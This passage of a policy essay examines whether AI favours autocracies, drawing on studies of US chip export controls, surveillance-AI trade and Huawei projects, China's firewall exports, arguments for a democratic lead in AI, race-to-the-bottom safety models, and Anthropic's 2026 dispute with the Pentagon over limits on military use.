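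It is hard to tell how much the controls have held China back. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. But that gap would be well within the range Epoch AI has already recorded, so it would not prove that the controls had started to work. Epoch's comparison also begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it can't show how large the gap would have been without them. American companies' greater spending would probably have given them some lead anyway.

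*Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov 2026) reports that Chinese developers have partly made up for the shortage by using their chips more efficiently. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American ones, a method called distillation, but analysts think this explains only part of their progress. To the extent that Chinese companies rely on distillation, the gap in months understates the American lead in invention, because a company that learns from a rival's model can follow closely but would find it harder to overtake.

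The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to use domestic chips. Gul reports that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese chips, and that it was among the three most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter by the end of the month. LongCat's popularity shows that a company can train a competitive model without American hardware, but it doesn't prove that Chinese chips are as good as Nvidia's, because price affects the ranking as well as quality.

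U.S. export controls on chips have probably slowed China's AI development by making computing power scarcer and more expensive, but nobody can say by how many months. Because a foreign government imposed the controls, their effect is little evidence of whether authoritarian rule itself makes a country worse at developing AI.

### The cost of political controls

The Chinese government also burdens its own developers by requiring security assessments, filters and retraining. These take staff and time, which a small company can spare less easily than Alibaba can. Yet hundreds of AI services have registered, so the rules have not stopped companies from entering the market. The government's block on ChatGPT also protects Chinese companies from a powerful foreign competitor.

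Censorship probably does little damage to a model's coding or mathematics. It could do more harm to the model's advice on history, law or economic policy, but most tests comparing American and Chinese models would not reveal this. Foreign customers may also distrust a censored model, though they can avoid some of the censorship by running an open-weight copy themselves.

The effect of founders' fear of the state is even harder to measure. After what happened to Jack Ma, some may have avoided ambitious projects or left China, and no one can count the companies they never started. But enough people still take the risk to keep competition fierce. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies building competitive models, so China would still be in the race if one or two failed.

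Other autocrats can learn only so much from China, because the Party tolerates no political rivals but lets private companies compete for customers and staff. An autocracy that gave its whole AI industry to the ruler's relatives would have the fear and censorship without the competition. Even a country that is good at face recognition may not do well in language models. Beraja and colleagues rank Russia among the world's leading producers of face-recognition software, but no Russian language model has reached the frontier.

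### Inventing AI and using it

In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, the political scientist explains that technologies matter only once they spread to the people who could use them. This is especially true of general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which nearly every part of an economy can use. On this view, the country that adopts AI most widely will gain more economic power than the one that builds the first or best model.

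Suppose one country's AI raises a company's output by 20 per cent, but only 10 per cent of its companies use it. If all the companies are the same size, national output rises by 2 per cent. Another country has an older AI that raises a company's output by only 15 per cent, but 40 per cent of its companies use it, so its national output rises by 6 per cent.

*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) argues that people overestimate China's power because they look at its inventions and neglect how slowly new technology spreads through its economy. The Soviet Union had the same weakness after the Second World War. It made impressive scientific advances but did not spread them widely. If Ding is right, China could build AI models as good as America's and still gain less from them than America does.

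China has since worked hard to spread the use of AI. Gul writes that Chinese companies care more about practical uses of AI, while American companies aim for artificial general intelligence. Cheap open-weight models should also help AI spread, because a factory can adapt one without paying an American company for every answer. But American companies can download the same models, so China does not keep all the benefit of its inventions.

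As Hwang's argument suggests, an authoritarian government can order hospitals and ministries to use AI. But officials whose careers depend on adoption have reason to exaggerate it, so these orders may produce less real use than official figures imply. In September 2026 China's minister of state security wrote that AI products had more than 500 million users in the country. That figure counts someone who asks a chatbot for recipes the same as an engineer who uses AI to redesign a production line, so it does not show whether China has overcome the weakness Ding describes.

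### Can open societies govern AI?

Gardels (2026), who quotes the minister's article in *Why China Will Rule AI*, argues that open societies are at a disadvantage for a different reason. He says that Western scientists, companies and politicians argue endlessly about the dangers of AI, but no Western institution has the authority to control it. In his view, the Chinese Communist Party has that authority and will use it against any AI that threatens its rule. Despite its title, the essay is mainly about who can govern AI, and does not show that China will build better models.

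Gardels is right that a one-party state can impose rules faster than a divided legislature can. But the power to restrain a company overnight also makes investors afraid of losing what they build, and a government can use it to enforce the wrong rule. The minister's list of dangers starts with political rumours and threats to the Party's ideology, so an AI system could avoid those and still be unsafe in other ways.

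Authority over companies also doesn't solve the technical problem of making AI follow instructions. China's success with open-weight models further weakens the Party's control. In another essay, *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Gardels calls it a paradox that a closed society leads the world in open models. Once a Chinese company publishes a model, people abroad can copy and modify it, and the Party cannot take it back.

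## Does competition between the great powers spread autocracy to other countries?

Chinese and American companies sell AI to governments worldwide, and the leaders of both countries want others to depend on their technology. A government that buys its cameras from an autocracy might start to govern autocratically. Great powers have spread their political systems before, but mostly after wars and collapses.

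### Waves of regime change

In *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that democracy and its rivals spread in waves because power shifts suddenly between the leading states. He calls such a shift a "hegemonic shock" and describes three ways it can change other countries' governments. The rising power can impose its system by force (coercion) or win countries over with trade and aid (patronage). Other countries may also copy its system (imitation) because they take the rising power's success as evidence that the system works. Gunitsky's statistical tests strongly supported the theory for the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism, even after he allowed for conditions inside each country and the influence of neighbours.

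The democratic wave after the First World War came mainly from imitation. More than a dozen new European states adopted parliaments, civil liberties and universal suffrage, according to Gunitsky's *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring* (2014), although the United States did little to promote democracy there. The wave later collapsed entirely.

The United States and the Soviet Union both emerged from the Second World War as great powers, so both of their systems of government spread, largely through force and money. The United States and its allies occupied Japan and western Germany and built democracies there, while American aid under the Marshall Plan encouraged western Europe to choose democracy over communism. The Soviet Union imposed communist governments on eastern Europe.

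The last wave began in 1989, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped using the threat of invasion to keep eastern Europe communist. Opposition groups there had wanted reform for years but could do little while the Red Army was ready to use force against them. By the time the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, communist governments had fallen across the region. Democracy also spread for a while in sub-Saharan Africa.

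This case fits the theory less neatly than the other two. In a 2019 discussion of Gunitsky's book *Aftershocks* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*), Kyle Lascurettes pointed out that a common index of national power still ranked the Soviet Union above the United States in the mid-1980s. The Soviet score dropped most steeply between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments had started to fall, so regime change may have caused the shift in power. Gunitsky accepted that Soviet reforms had caused the shock, but replied that it affected other countries much as earlier shocks had.

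Waves of democracy also tend to recede. A shock briefly unites groups that have little in common and encourages people to attempt democracy where it is unlikely to succeed. Later the coalitions split, rulers learn how to resist, and the great power turns its attention elsewhere. Gunitsky compares the result to a stock market bubble. He also describes waves that had nothing to do with great powers, such as the revolutions of 1848 and the Arab Spring, which spread from one country to the next.

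### What would count as an AI shock?

Gunitsky's theory applies to sudden changes that people notice at the time. AI has not yet caused one, since Chinese models have stayed only months behind American ones. It might if one country automated most of its work years before the other, or if the American AI boom ended in a financial crisis while China kept growing.

In the roundtable, Gunitsky wrote that if China's gradual rise became sudden, perhaps because an economic crisis discredited democracy, more countries would probably turn to stronger centralised rule. Something like this happened in the 1930s, when the Great Depression damaged the American model's reputation and Germany's recovery made fascism attractive. As Lascurettes noted, Germany never became more powerful than the United States, so the fascist wave depended largely on what people believed about the two systems.

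A shift in power driven by AI could affect other countries' governments through any of Gunitsky's mechanisms. The winner could use AI weapons to overthrow foreign governments, though China has so far preferred business deals to promoting its system. Gunitsky doubts that this restraint will last. The winner could also offer chips, models and loans to friendly governments.

Whether other countries imitated the winner would depend on how the winner governed itself. Gunitsky thinks the United States has helped democracy mainly by being an example worth copying, and much less by promoting it directly. If the United States won the AI race but weakened its own courts and legislature, its victory would do less to make democracy attractive. If both powers pulled far ahead of everyone else, the events of 1945 suggest that each might spread its own system.

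### Who sells surveillance AI, and who buys it

Researchers have no natural experiment to study, so they have looked at trade. The most detailed record of this trade is in the 2025 version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who also measured the effect of police AI on protest in China. They started with the sources behind a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report, then searched company websites and news stories, and finally added companies from a financial database. Software extracted the details of each deal, and a person checked them.

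Researchers found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 in which 36 countries sold surveillance AI to 136. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215, so the other 34 sellers made almost three-quarters of them. China sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies and the United States to 57.

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much as other countries, partly because they are richer. These are the average numbers of deals per country among the 100 largest economies:

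| Seller | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 18.2 | 8.5 |

China was the supplier in about a quarter of the surveillance AI deals in weak democracies and autocracies, compared with 9 per cent in mature democracies. But even the less democratic countries bought most of their surveillance AI elsewhere.

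China might sell more to these governments simply because it sells them more of everything. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of goods related to other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. For each category they recorded only whether one country sold to another at all. They then estimated China's bias, allowing for distance and the size of the buyer's economy:

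bias = (chance of selling AI to a weak democracy or autocracy − chance of selling it to a mature democracy) − (the same difference for other technologies)

The estimated bias toward buying surveillance AI from China was 22 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 42. The estimate for the United States was close to zero. Chinese aid did not explain the bias, because countries that received more of it were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. China was also 47 percentage points more likely than other countries to export surveillance AI, relative to the other technologies. Beraja and colleagues think that subsidies, police contracts and government data all helped Chinese companies.

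American restraint doesn't seem to account for the difference either. Of the 23 American companies in the data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced limits on such sales, the earliest in 2018. In deals up to 2017, the estimate of China's bias was 17 points, though it was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. American sales in those years leaned clearly towards mature democracies.

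The comparison with other technologies adds little. The categories are broad enough to include steam turbines, and China probably sells goods in these categories to nearly every country. Regime type changed the chance of such a sale by only 0.4 points, so subtracting that difference hardly affects the result.

The claim that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI" holds only relative to their imports of other advanced goods. After allowing for income and distance, they were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to buy those other goods from any given country, but only about 0.5 points less likely to buy surveillance AI.

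Beraja and colleagues counted only public deals, so secret sales are missing. American companies might be more reluctant than Chinese ones to announce sales to dictators, but comparing China with all sellers except the United States gave similar results. The count also gives small and large contracts equal weight, because the price is known for only about 5 per cent of deals. Some of the deals have little to do with repression, such as the German company Bosch's sale of security equipment for the bridge that links Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau.

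### Buying in years of unrest

If governments buy Chinese AI to control their people, they should buy more of it when unrest is higher. Beraja and colleagues compared each weak democracy or autocracy with itself in other years, using counts of unrest from news reports. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a Chinese surveillance AI deal that year was 7 percentage points higher, or 9 to 10 points higher once they allowed for each country's long-term trend. The first estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level and the others at the 5 per cent level.

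Deals had not been rising before the unrest, and they did not stay higher in the following two years. But the data are yearly, so it is unclear whether a deal in the same year came before or after the protests. The measure of unrest is also very broad, including sanctions, investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

Several comparisons support the idea that these governments were looking for tools of control. In years of unrest they also bought more Chinese weapons, but Chinese investment in their infrastructure did not rise. Their purchases of American surveillance AI did not rise with unrest, and neither did mature democracies' purchases of Chinese AI.

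### What happened to elections

The researchers also found that, among 46 weak democracies and autocracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during years of high unrest had a larger decline in election quality between the mid-2000s and the end of the 2010s. They measured election quality with an index that covers, for instance, whether the opposition could run and whether the media were biased.

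This does not show that the AI damaged the elections. A president who plans to stay in power may buy cameras and harass the opposition in the same year, and Beraja and colleagues suggest that both may result from a move towards greater control. When they repeated the analysis for American AI, the estimated decline was slightly larger, though less certain. If that result is right, the buyer's intentions matter, not the seller's form of government.

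The trade study found no decline in mature democracies that bought Chinese AI. This fits an argument in Nepali Times' *Can democracy survive AI?* that mature democracies and consolidated autocracies are both fairly stable, while countries in between are the most likely to break down under stress. The trade study can't test this fully because it groups weak democracies with autocracies.

Beraja and colleagues also counted how many countries in this group became consolidated democracies. Only one of the 21 that bought an above-average amount of Chinese AI in years of high unrest became one, compared with five of the other 23. But if the AI had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in five.

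### Huawei's customers

The political scientists Carter and Carter came closer to measuring the effects of Chinese technology. They examined 153 projects by Huawei, China's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They used countries without Huawei projects to estimate how much digital repression each recipient country would have had without one. In autocracies that received projects, surveillance, internet shutdowns, website blocking and arrests for online posts all rose above the estimates.

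They found no such general increase in democracies, but some elected governments used Huawei's technology for repression. Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism* gives the example of India, a world leader in periodic internet shutdowns. Democracies whose elected leaders had weakened their institutions seemed more likely to shut down the internet or monitor the media, but were unlikely to use Huawei's technology to block websites or arrest people for their online activity.

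Carter and Carter found that market size, demand for cheap telecommunications and earlier Chinese aid explained where Huawei's projects went, but regime type did not. These results seem to contradict the trade study, which found the opposite for both aid and regime type. The likely reason is that the trade study covers surveillance AI, whereas many Huawei projects are ordinary phone and data networks, which every government wants. Because regime type did not explain where Huawei's projects went, the increase in repression is harder to dismiss as the result of repressive governments choosing repressive tools. Still, an autocrat who was already planning a crackdown might have timed his purchase to coincide with it.

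### China's firewall abroad

Files leaked in September 2025 showed that Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, exports equipment that inspects a country's internet traffic and blocks what the customer chooses. Geedge was founded in 2018 by Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering the internet. The leak contained more than 100,000 files, including the company's source code.

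Researchers used the code to reconstruct Geedge's main product and compared its behaviour with the Great Firewall's. The product matched one of the three filtering systems that researchers have identified in the Great Firewall, as Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*. Geedge's foreign customers are therefore getting something close to part of what China uses at home. The researchers also found that the code was badly written and had many bugs, which could help people build tools to get round the filtering.

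The leaked files identify Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar as customers. *Shadows of control*, a set of slides from a meeting of the IETF, an internet standards body, adds one more country that researchers have not identified. It also notes that another Chinese company, CEIEC, had earlier sold firewall technology to Venezuela.

Repression in Pakistan and Myanmar began before the Chinese company Geedge arrived. Pakistan was already filtering the internet, and a Canadian company, Sandvine, had supplied its monitoring system. Sandvine ended the contract under pressure from American sanctions. Geedge took over in 2023 and built on Sandvine's hardware, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). The upgraded system could detect and block tools for evading censorship. In Myanmar, Geedge began work two years after the army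 overthrew the elected government.

This trade also involves European technology. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes* (2025) describes an investigation by several newsrooms that found links between Geedge and European firms. One of them, the French defence company Thales, replied that it had nothing to do with the surveillance function of Geedge's product, which did not need Thales's software to work.

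Companies in democracies also sell surveillance tools that Chinese companies are not known for selling. The Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware, which can take over a target's phone, to governments including Hungary's. A senior politician from Viktor Orbán's party admitted the purchase in 2021. By then, the party had been weakening Hungary's courts and press for a decade.

### Chips for monarchies, models for anyone

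In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications, with help from government lenders. The programme aimed to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The order did not make exports conditional on how the buyer's government treats its people.

The largest deals have been with Gulf monarchies, where citizens cannot elect their rulers. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. That November the American government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

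The conditions Washington attached were about security. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and the two Gulf companies had to promise to prevent the chips from being diverted to China. In Gunitsky's terms this is patronage, but its purpose is to win allies, whatever their form of government. The United States often did the same during the Cold War, when it supported anti-communist dictators.

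The chips could also strengthen the monarchies at home. The same chips could run medical research or search a population's messages, and a seller cannot easily check which. The deals could also bring the rulers new income that does not depend on their citizens' work, though both countries already have such income from oil.

China's most widely available AI exports are its open-weight models, which governments and their opponents can use for free and without a contract. Studies that count deals will therefore miss this kind of influence. Chinese officials have also promised to share AI with developing countries, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. A downloaded model may carry some of China's political slant, but it gives Beijing little power over the user because nobody can switch it off from abroad.

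Users of the most advanced American models lack that protection. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut down access to both, according to Techdirt's *export controls*. A foreign ministry that had just started to rely on them would have had to find a replacement at once.

Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build AI or how governments regulate it. Most countries do have little say over frontier AI, but many can still choose their suppliers. The Emirates got better chips by giving up Chinese equipment. A poorer country can combine Chinese cameras and an open-weight model with an American cloud service, unless one of the two powers forces it to choose.

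### Do exporters change regimes?

Most of this evidence suggests that governments buy surveillance AI for purposes they already had. Domestic unrest is associated with purchases of Chinese surveillance AI, but not with Chinese investment. Elections seem to deteriorate as much where the AI is American as where it is Chinese. Mature democracies buy more surveillance technology than other countries, including some from China, without any visible harm to their elections. None of the studies identifies a country that was content with democracy before it bought Chinese surveillance technology and turned away from democracy afterward.

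Exporters can still affect how much digital repression a government is able to carry out. The increase in digital repression among Huawei's autocratic customers suggests that some of them gained abilities they would otherwise have lacked. Suppliers may also provide the skills to use the equipment. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan police read the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition leader, after the police had failed to do so themselves. Huawei denied this.

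Competition between the great powers makes it easier for rulers to find such help, because a government that one side refuses can turn to the other. American pressure pushed Sandvine out of Pakistan, but a Chinese replacement was available, and Pakistan ended up with a more capable system.

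## Would a lead in AI for the democracies protect democracy?

Many people who fear AI in the hands of dictators conclude that democracies must stay ahead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a strategy for this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, and feared it would improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by building it quickly, protecting its chip supply and delaying its rivals' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually, even its adversaries would gain more by joining than by competing.

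Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more urgent case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to take over AI research within a few years and then surpass people at almost everything. He argued that a lead of a year or two could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technology was against Iraq in 1991, and might let the leading country disable a rival's nuclear weapons.

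### Four premises

The argument for a democratic lead needs four premises:

1. AI may give the country that leads a decisive military and economic advantage.
2. An autocracy with that advantage would entrench itself at home and coerce other countries.
3. A democracy would use the advantage better.
4. Democracies can win the lead without causing a war or a disastrous accident, and without losing their own freedoms on the way.

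Amodei and Aschenbrenner differ most over who should control the technology. Aschenbrenner expected the American government to run a secret AI project by about 2028. He trusted a constitution with two centuries of checks and balances more than the judgement of a company's chief executive. Amodei, who is chief executive of an AI company, has a strategy that does not require the government to take over the AI companies.

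Amodei wrote more about how democracies might abuse AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He put the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, but also listed democratic governments and AI companies. The Decoder quotes his rule that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a democracy's own people. He found autonomous weapons and AI strategic advisers harder to judge, and worried that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

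Anthropic gains when the United States holds back the company's Chinese competitors, and critics accuse it of stoking fear for that reason. Amodei replies that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Neither Anthropic's financial interest nor the revenue it gave up shows whether the argument for a democratic lead in AI is right.

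### How much a head start is worth

The United States leads China in AI by an average of seven months, a gap that looks small today but could become very large if AI took over AI research. If that made progress ten times faster, the United States would advance as far in seven months as it now does in nearly six years (7 × 10 = 70 months). China might automate its own research seven months later, but the gap would stay just as wide for as long as both countries kept up the same pace.

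Several things could keep the gap smaller. A rival can steal the leader's model or train its own on that model's outputs. Research also requires experiments, which take time and scarce chips, and a better missile designed with AI still has to be built in a factory.

The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. After destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States did not use its monopoly to conquer other countries, which gives some reason to hope that a democracy would show restraint. But the monopoly did little for democracy in eastern Europe. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and a few months later the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. American leaders had only a few dozen bombs and did not want another war, which limited the influence they gained from the monopoly.

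A lead would do even less for people who already live under autocracy, because their rulers do not need the best AI. Feldstein and Joshi point out that advanced models are becoming cheaper to run, so governments with little money or expertise can use them for repression. Amodei hopes democracies can use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder. That would probably be difficult, judging by the Beijing students who ignored free access to foreign news.

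The danger of an autocratic lead is clearest for Taiwan, a democracy of 23 million people that China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. A decisive advantage in AI could let China win a war that it would not risk today. It is less certain that China would use a lead against more distant countries, since it has so far preferred business deals. Advanced AI could plausibly entrench the Communist Party at home, but this is unproven because the best studies of AI and protest in China cover local unrest and much weaker technology.

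### Would rivals allow it?

A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to strike first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that other states would therefore sabotage any one state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. Rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks, then openly attack the power supply of data centres, and finally bomb the data centres. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. It argues that a crash programme like the one that produced the atomic bomb would be more likely to provoke an attack than to secure a safe monopoly.

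The analogy with nuclear weapons has weaknesses. A missile launch is easy to detect, but nobody outside a laboratory may notice that its researchers have found a much better training method. A government might therefore attack too late, or attack a project that posed no threat. Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges but did not end Iran's nuclear programme. If threats of sabotage are not credible, they will not deter a bid for dominance. Even then, the United States could not count on China to fall behind without responding.

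Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, questions whether the race exists in the form Americans describe. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first. He also warns that talk of a race can start one, because each side then treats caution as defeat.

Official plans give Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument some support. The White House called its July 2025 strategy *Winning the Race*. China's "AI Plus" plan, published a month later, is mainly about spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. It aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices in key areas by 2027. However, the founder of DeepSeek has said that his company is trying to build artificial general intelligence, and a government could start a secret programme without changing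 its published plans. The argument is a good reason to doubt that China has already committed itself to such a race, but China could still do so later.

### Speed and safety

Racing can also make an accident more likely. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that can go faster by skipping safety work. The fastest team wins, but if it has skipped too much, its AI causes a disaster that harms everyone. When two teams know each other's abilities, the leader chooses this level of safety:

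safety = lead / enmity

Safety is the chance that the winner's AI does not cause a disaster. The lead is the most safety the leader could keep and still beat a rival that kept none. Enmity runs from 0, if a team would not mind the other winning, to 1, if it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

The formula follows from the second team's options. If the leader is very careful, the second team can overtake it by being less careful, but this is worth the added risk only if the second team badly wants to stop the leader from winning. The leader therefore cuts safety just enough to make overtaking unattractive, and has to cut more when the teams are more hostile.

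Suppose the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5. The leader keeps safety at 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. A policy that raised the lead to 0.5 without raising enmity would remove the risk. If it also raised enmity to 1, safety would fall to 0.5 and the chance of disaster would rise to 50 per cent.

Aschenbrenner makes a similar case for a lead, arguing that a country well ahead can slow down and test its systems. But each side in the model is a single team, while several competing companies hold the American lead. Each may fear that another American company will overtake it if it slows down. The lead over China would give the United States time to work on safety only if the government restrained all these companies.

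### The view from Beijing

China's government disputes that the contest is between democracies and autocracies. Its 2021 white paper *China: Democracy That Works* calls the country's system "whole-process people's democracy" and argues that a country's own people should judge whether it is democratic. But Chinese citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out, and those who publicly call the system undemocratic risk prison.

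In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China argued that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their social system. It opposed dividing countries by ideology, forming exclusive groups and using technological monopolies to hold others back. These principles suit a country trying to catch up, and China might care less about them if it took the lead. But poorer countries that depend on foreign AI have the same complaint.

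Not all Chinese scholars see the rivalry as an ideological struggle. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University argued in "The Age of Uneasy Peace" (2019) that China and the United States would compete mainly over markets and technology, and that nuclear weapons would keep them from a major war. On this view, an American campaign to win AI for democracy would add an ideological conflict to a rivalry the two countries could otherwise manage.

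The two countries have cooperated on a few dangers that threaten both. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, and Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio met in Beijing and called for a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. That November Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement included a way to check whether the other side was complying.

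### Does rivalry weaken democracy at home?

The political scientist Harold Lasswell warned in *The Garrison State* (1941) that constant preparation for war could put specialists in violence in charge of society, even in a democracy. Events in the United States during the Cold War gave his warning some support. The National Security Agency collected telegrams that Americans sent abroad, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation infiltrated and harassed civil rights groups. Both agencies did this in secret for years before Congress investigated them in 1975.

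Yet the United States did not become a garrison state. Aaron Friedberg argued in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) that Americans' distrust of central power limited taxes, conscription and government control of industry, and that these limits helped the country outlast the Soviet Union. Rivalry could even make a democracy more democratic. The historian Mary Dudziak showed in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that American officials supported desegregation partly because racism damaged the country's reputation abroad. The Justice Department told the Supreme Court in 1952 that segregation was helping communist propaganda.

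These benefits may be smaller in a competition over AI. The Cold War required millions of soldiers and workers, whose consent the government needed. A secret AI project would need far fewer people, and their work would be hard for journalists, judges and most members of Congress to see. During the Cold War, the United States also had to convince other countries that its system was better, but now it can attract them by offering chips instead.

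*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier (2025), describes how AGI could upset the balance between a government and its citizens. It uses Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that freedom survives in a "narrow corridor" where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to control the state. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch and control everyone, or companies, criminals and other private groups could become so capable that the government could no longer enforce its laws.

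Bullock, Hammond and Krier describe how AI changes government at three levels. It first takes over decisions that officials used to make with some discretion, such as whether to excuse a late form. Agencies then reorganise around automated systems, and finally the ways citizens influence policy change too. Automated decisions could be more consistent and less corrupt, but no clerk would be there to notice that a rule had produced a cruel result. The paper recommends technical safeguards, offices that combine AI with real human oversight, and rules that governments can adapt quickly. Its argument is theoretical, so it does not show how likely either outcome is. It suggests, though, that a country could win a race for AGI and still lose its freedom if its government grew stronger much faster than its courts, press and voters did.

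### AI surveillance in democracies

Democracies already use AI to watch people. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems:

| System | Country | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading number plates |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Comparing passers-by with a police watchlist |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Choosing welfare applications to investigate |
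| Lavender | Israel | Marking suspected militants |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Combining records and flagging people in Xinjiang |
| Sfera | Russia | Recognising faces in the Moscow metro |

The researchers used public documents, news investigations and technical evaluations to follow each system through ten stages, from the original idea to testing, launch and oversight. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies alike, though in different combinations. These included gathering administrative records for police use, gaps in the law, staff who ignored the rules on human oversight, and data that identified members of vulnerable groups. The researchers had expected the features to differ greatly between regimes.

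Accountability failed in two ways. Security and military agencies often ran centralised systems without formal outside oversight. Where companies, local police and other agencies each ran part of a system, no one was clearly accountable for the whole. Sania and colleagues think researchers pay too little attention to the second failure, which is likely to be common in democracies because they divide power among many bodies.

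The study can't show how common such features are, because the researchers chose surveillance and predictive policing systems with enough public information to study. It also treats systems as comparable even though their consequences range from a wrongly flagged welfare application to detention in Xinjiang or an air strike in Gaza.

The democracies in the study also had ways to correct mistakes. Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck after a pilot showed that it was still biased, as MIT Technology Review and Lighthouse Reports reported in 2025. In the United States, several cities ended their contracts with Flock after 404 Media reported that local police had searched its network on behalf of immigration agents. In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for.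 The force wrote new rules and resumed using the technology. The European Union has banned most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and missing people.

Democracies also build repressive tools, but they have more ways to expose and stop them. These checks work much less well when a system is secret, as military and intelligence systems often are.

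### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the American defence department fought publicly over who should limit the military's use of AI. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the department gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

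In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that autonomous weapons might become essential for national defence, but considered today's models too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved.

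The department had said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove people from targeting decisions (Fortune, 2026). It objected that a supplier wanted to set limits on the armed forces. On 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, threatening otherwise to label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

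Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave agencies such as the defence department up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning, one of his under-secretaries wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

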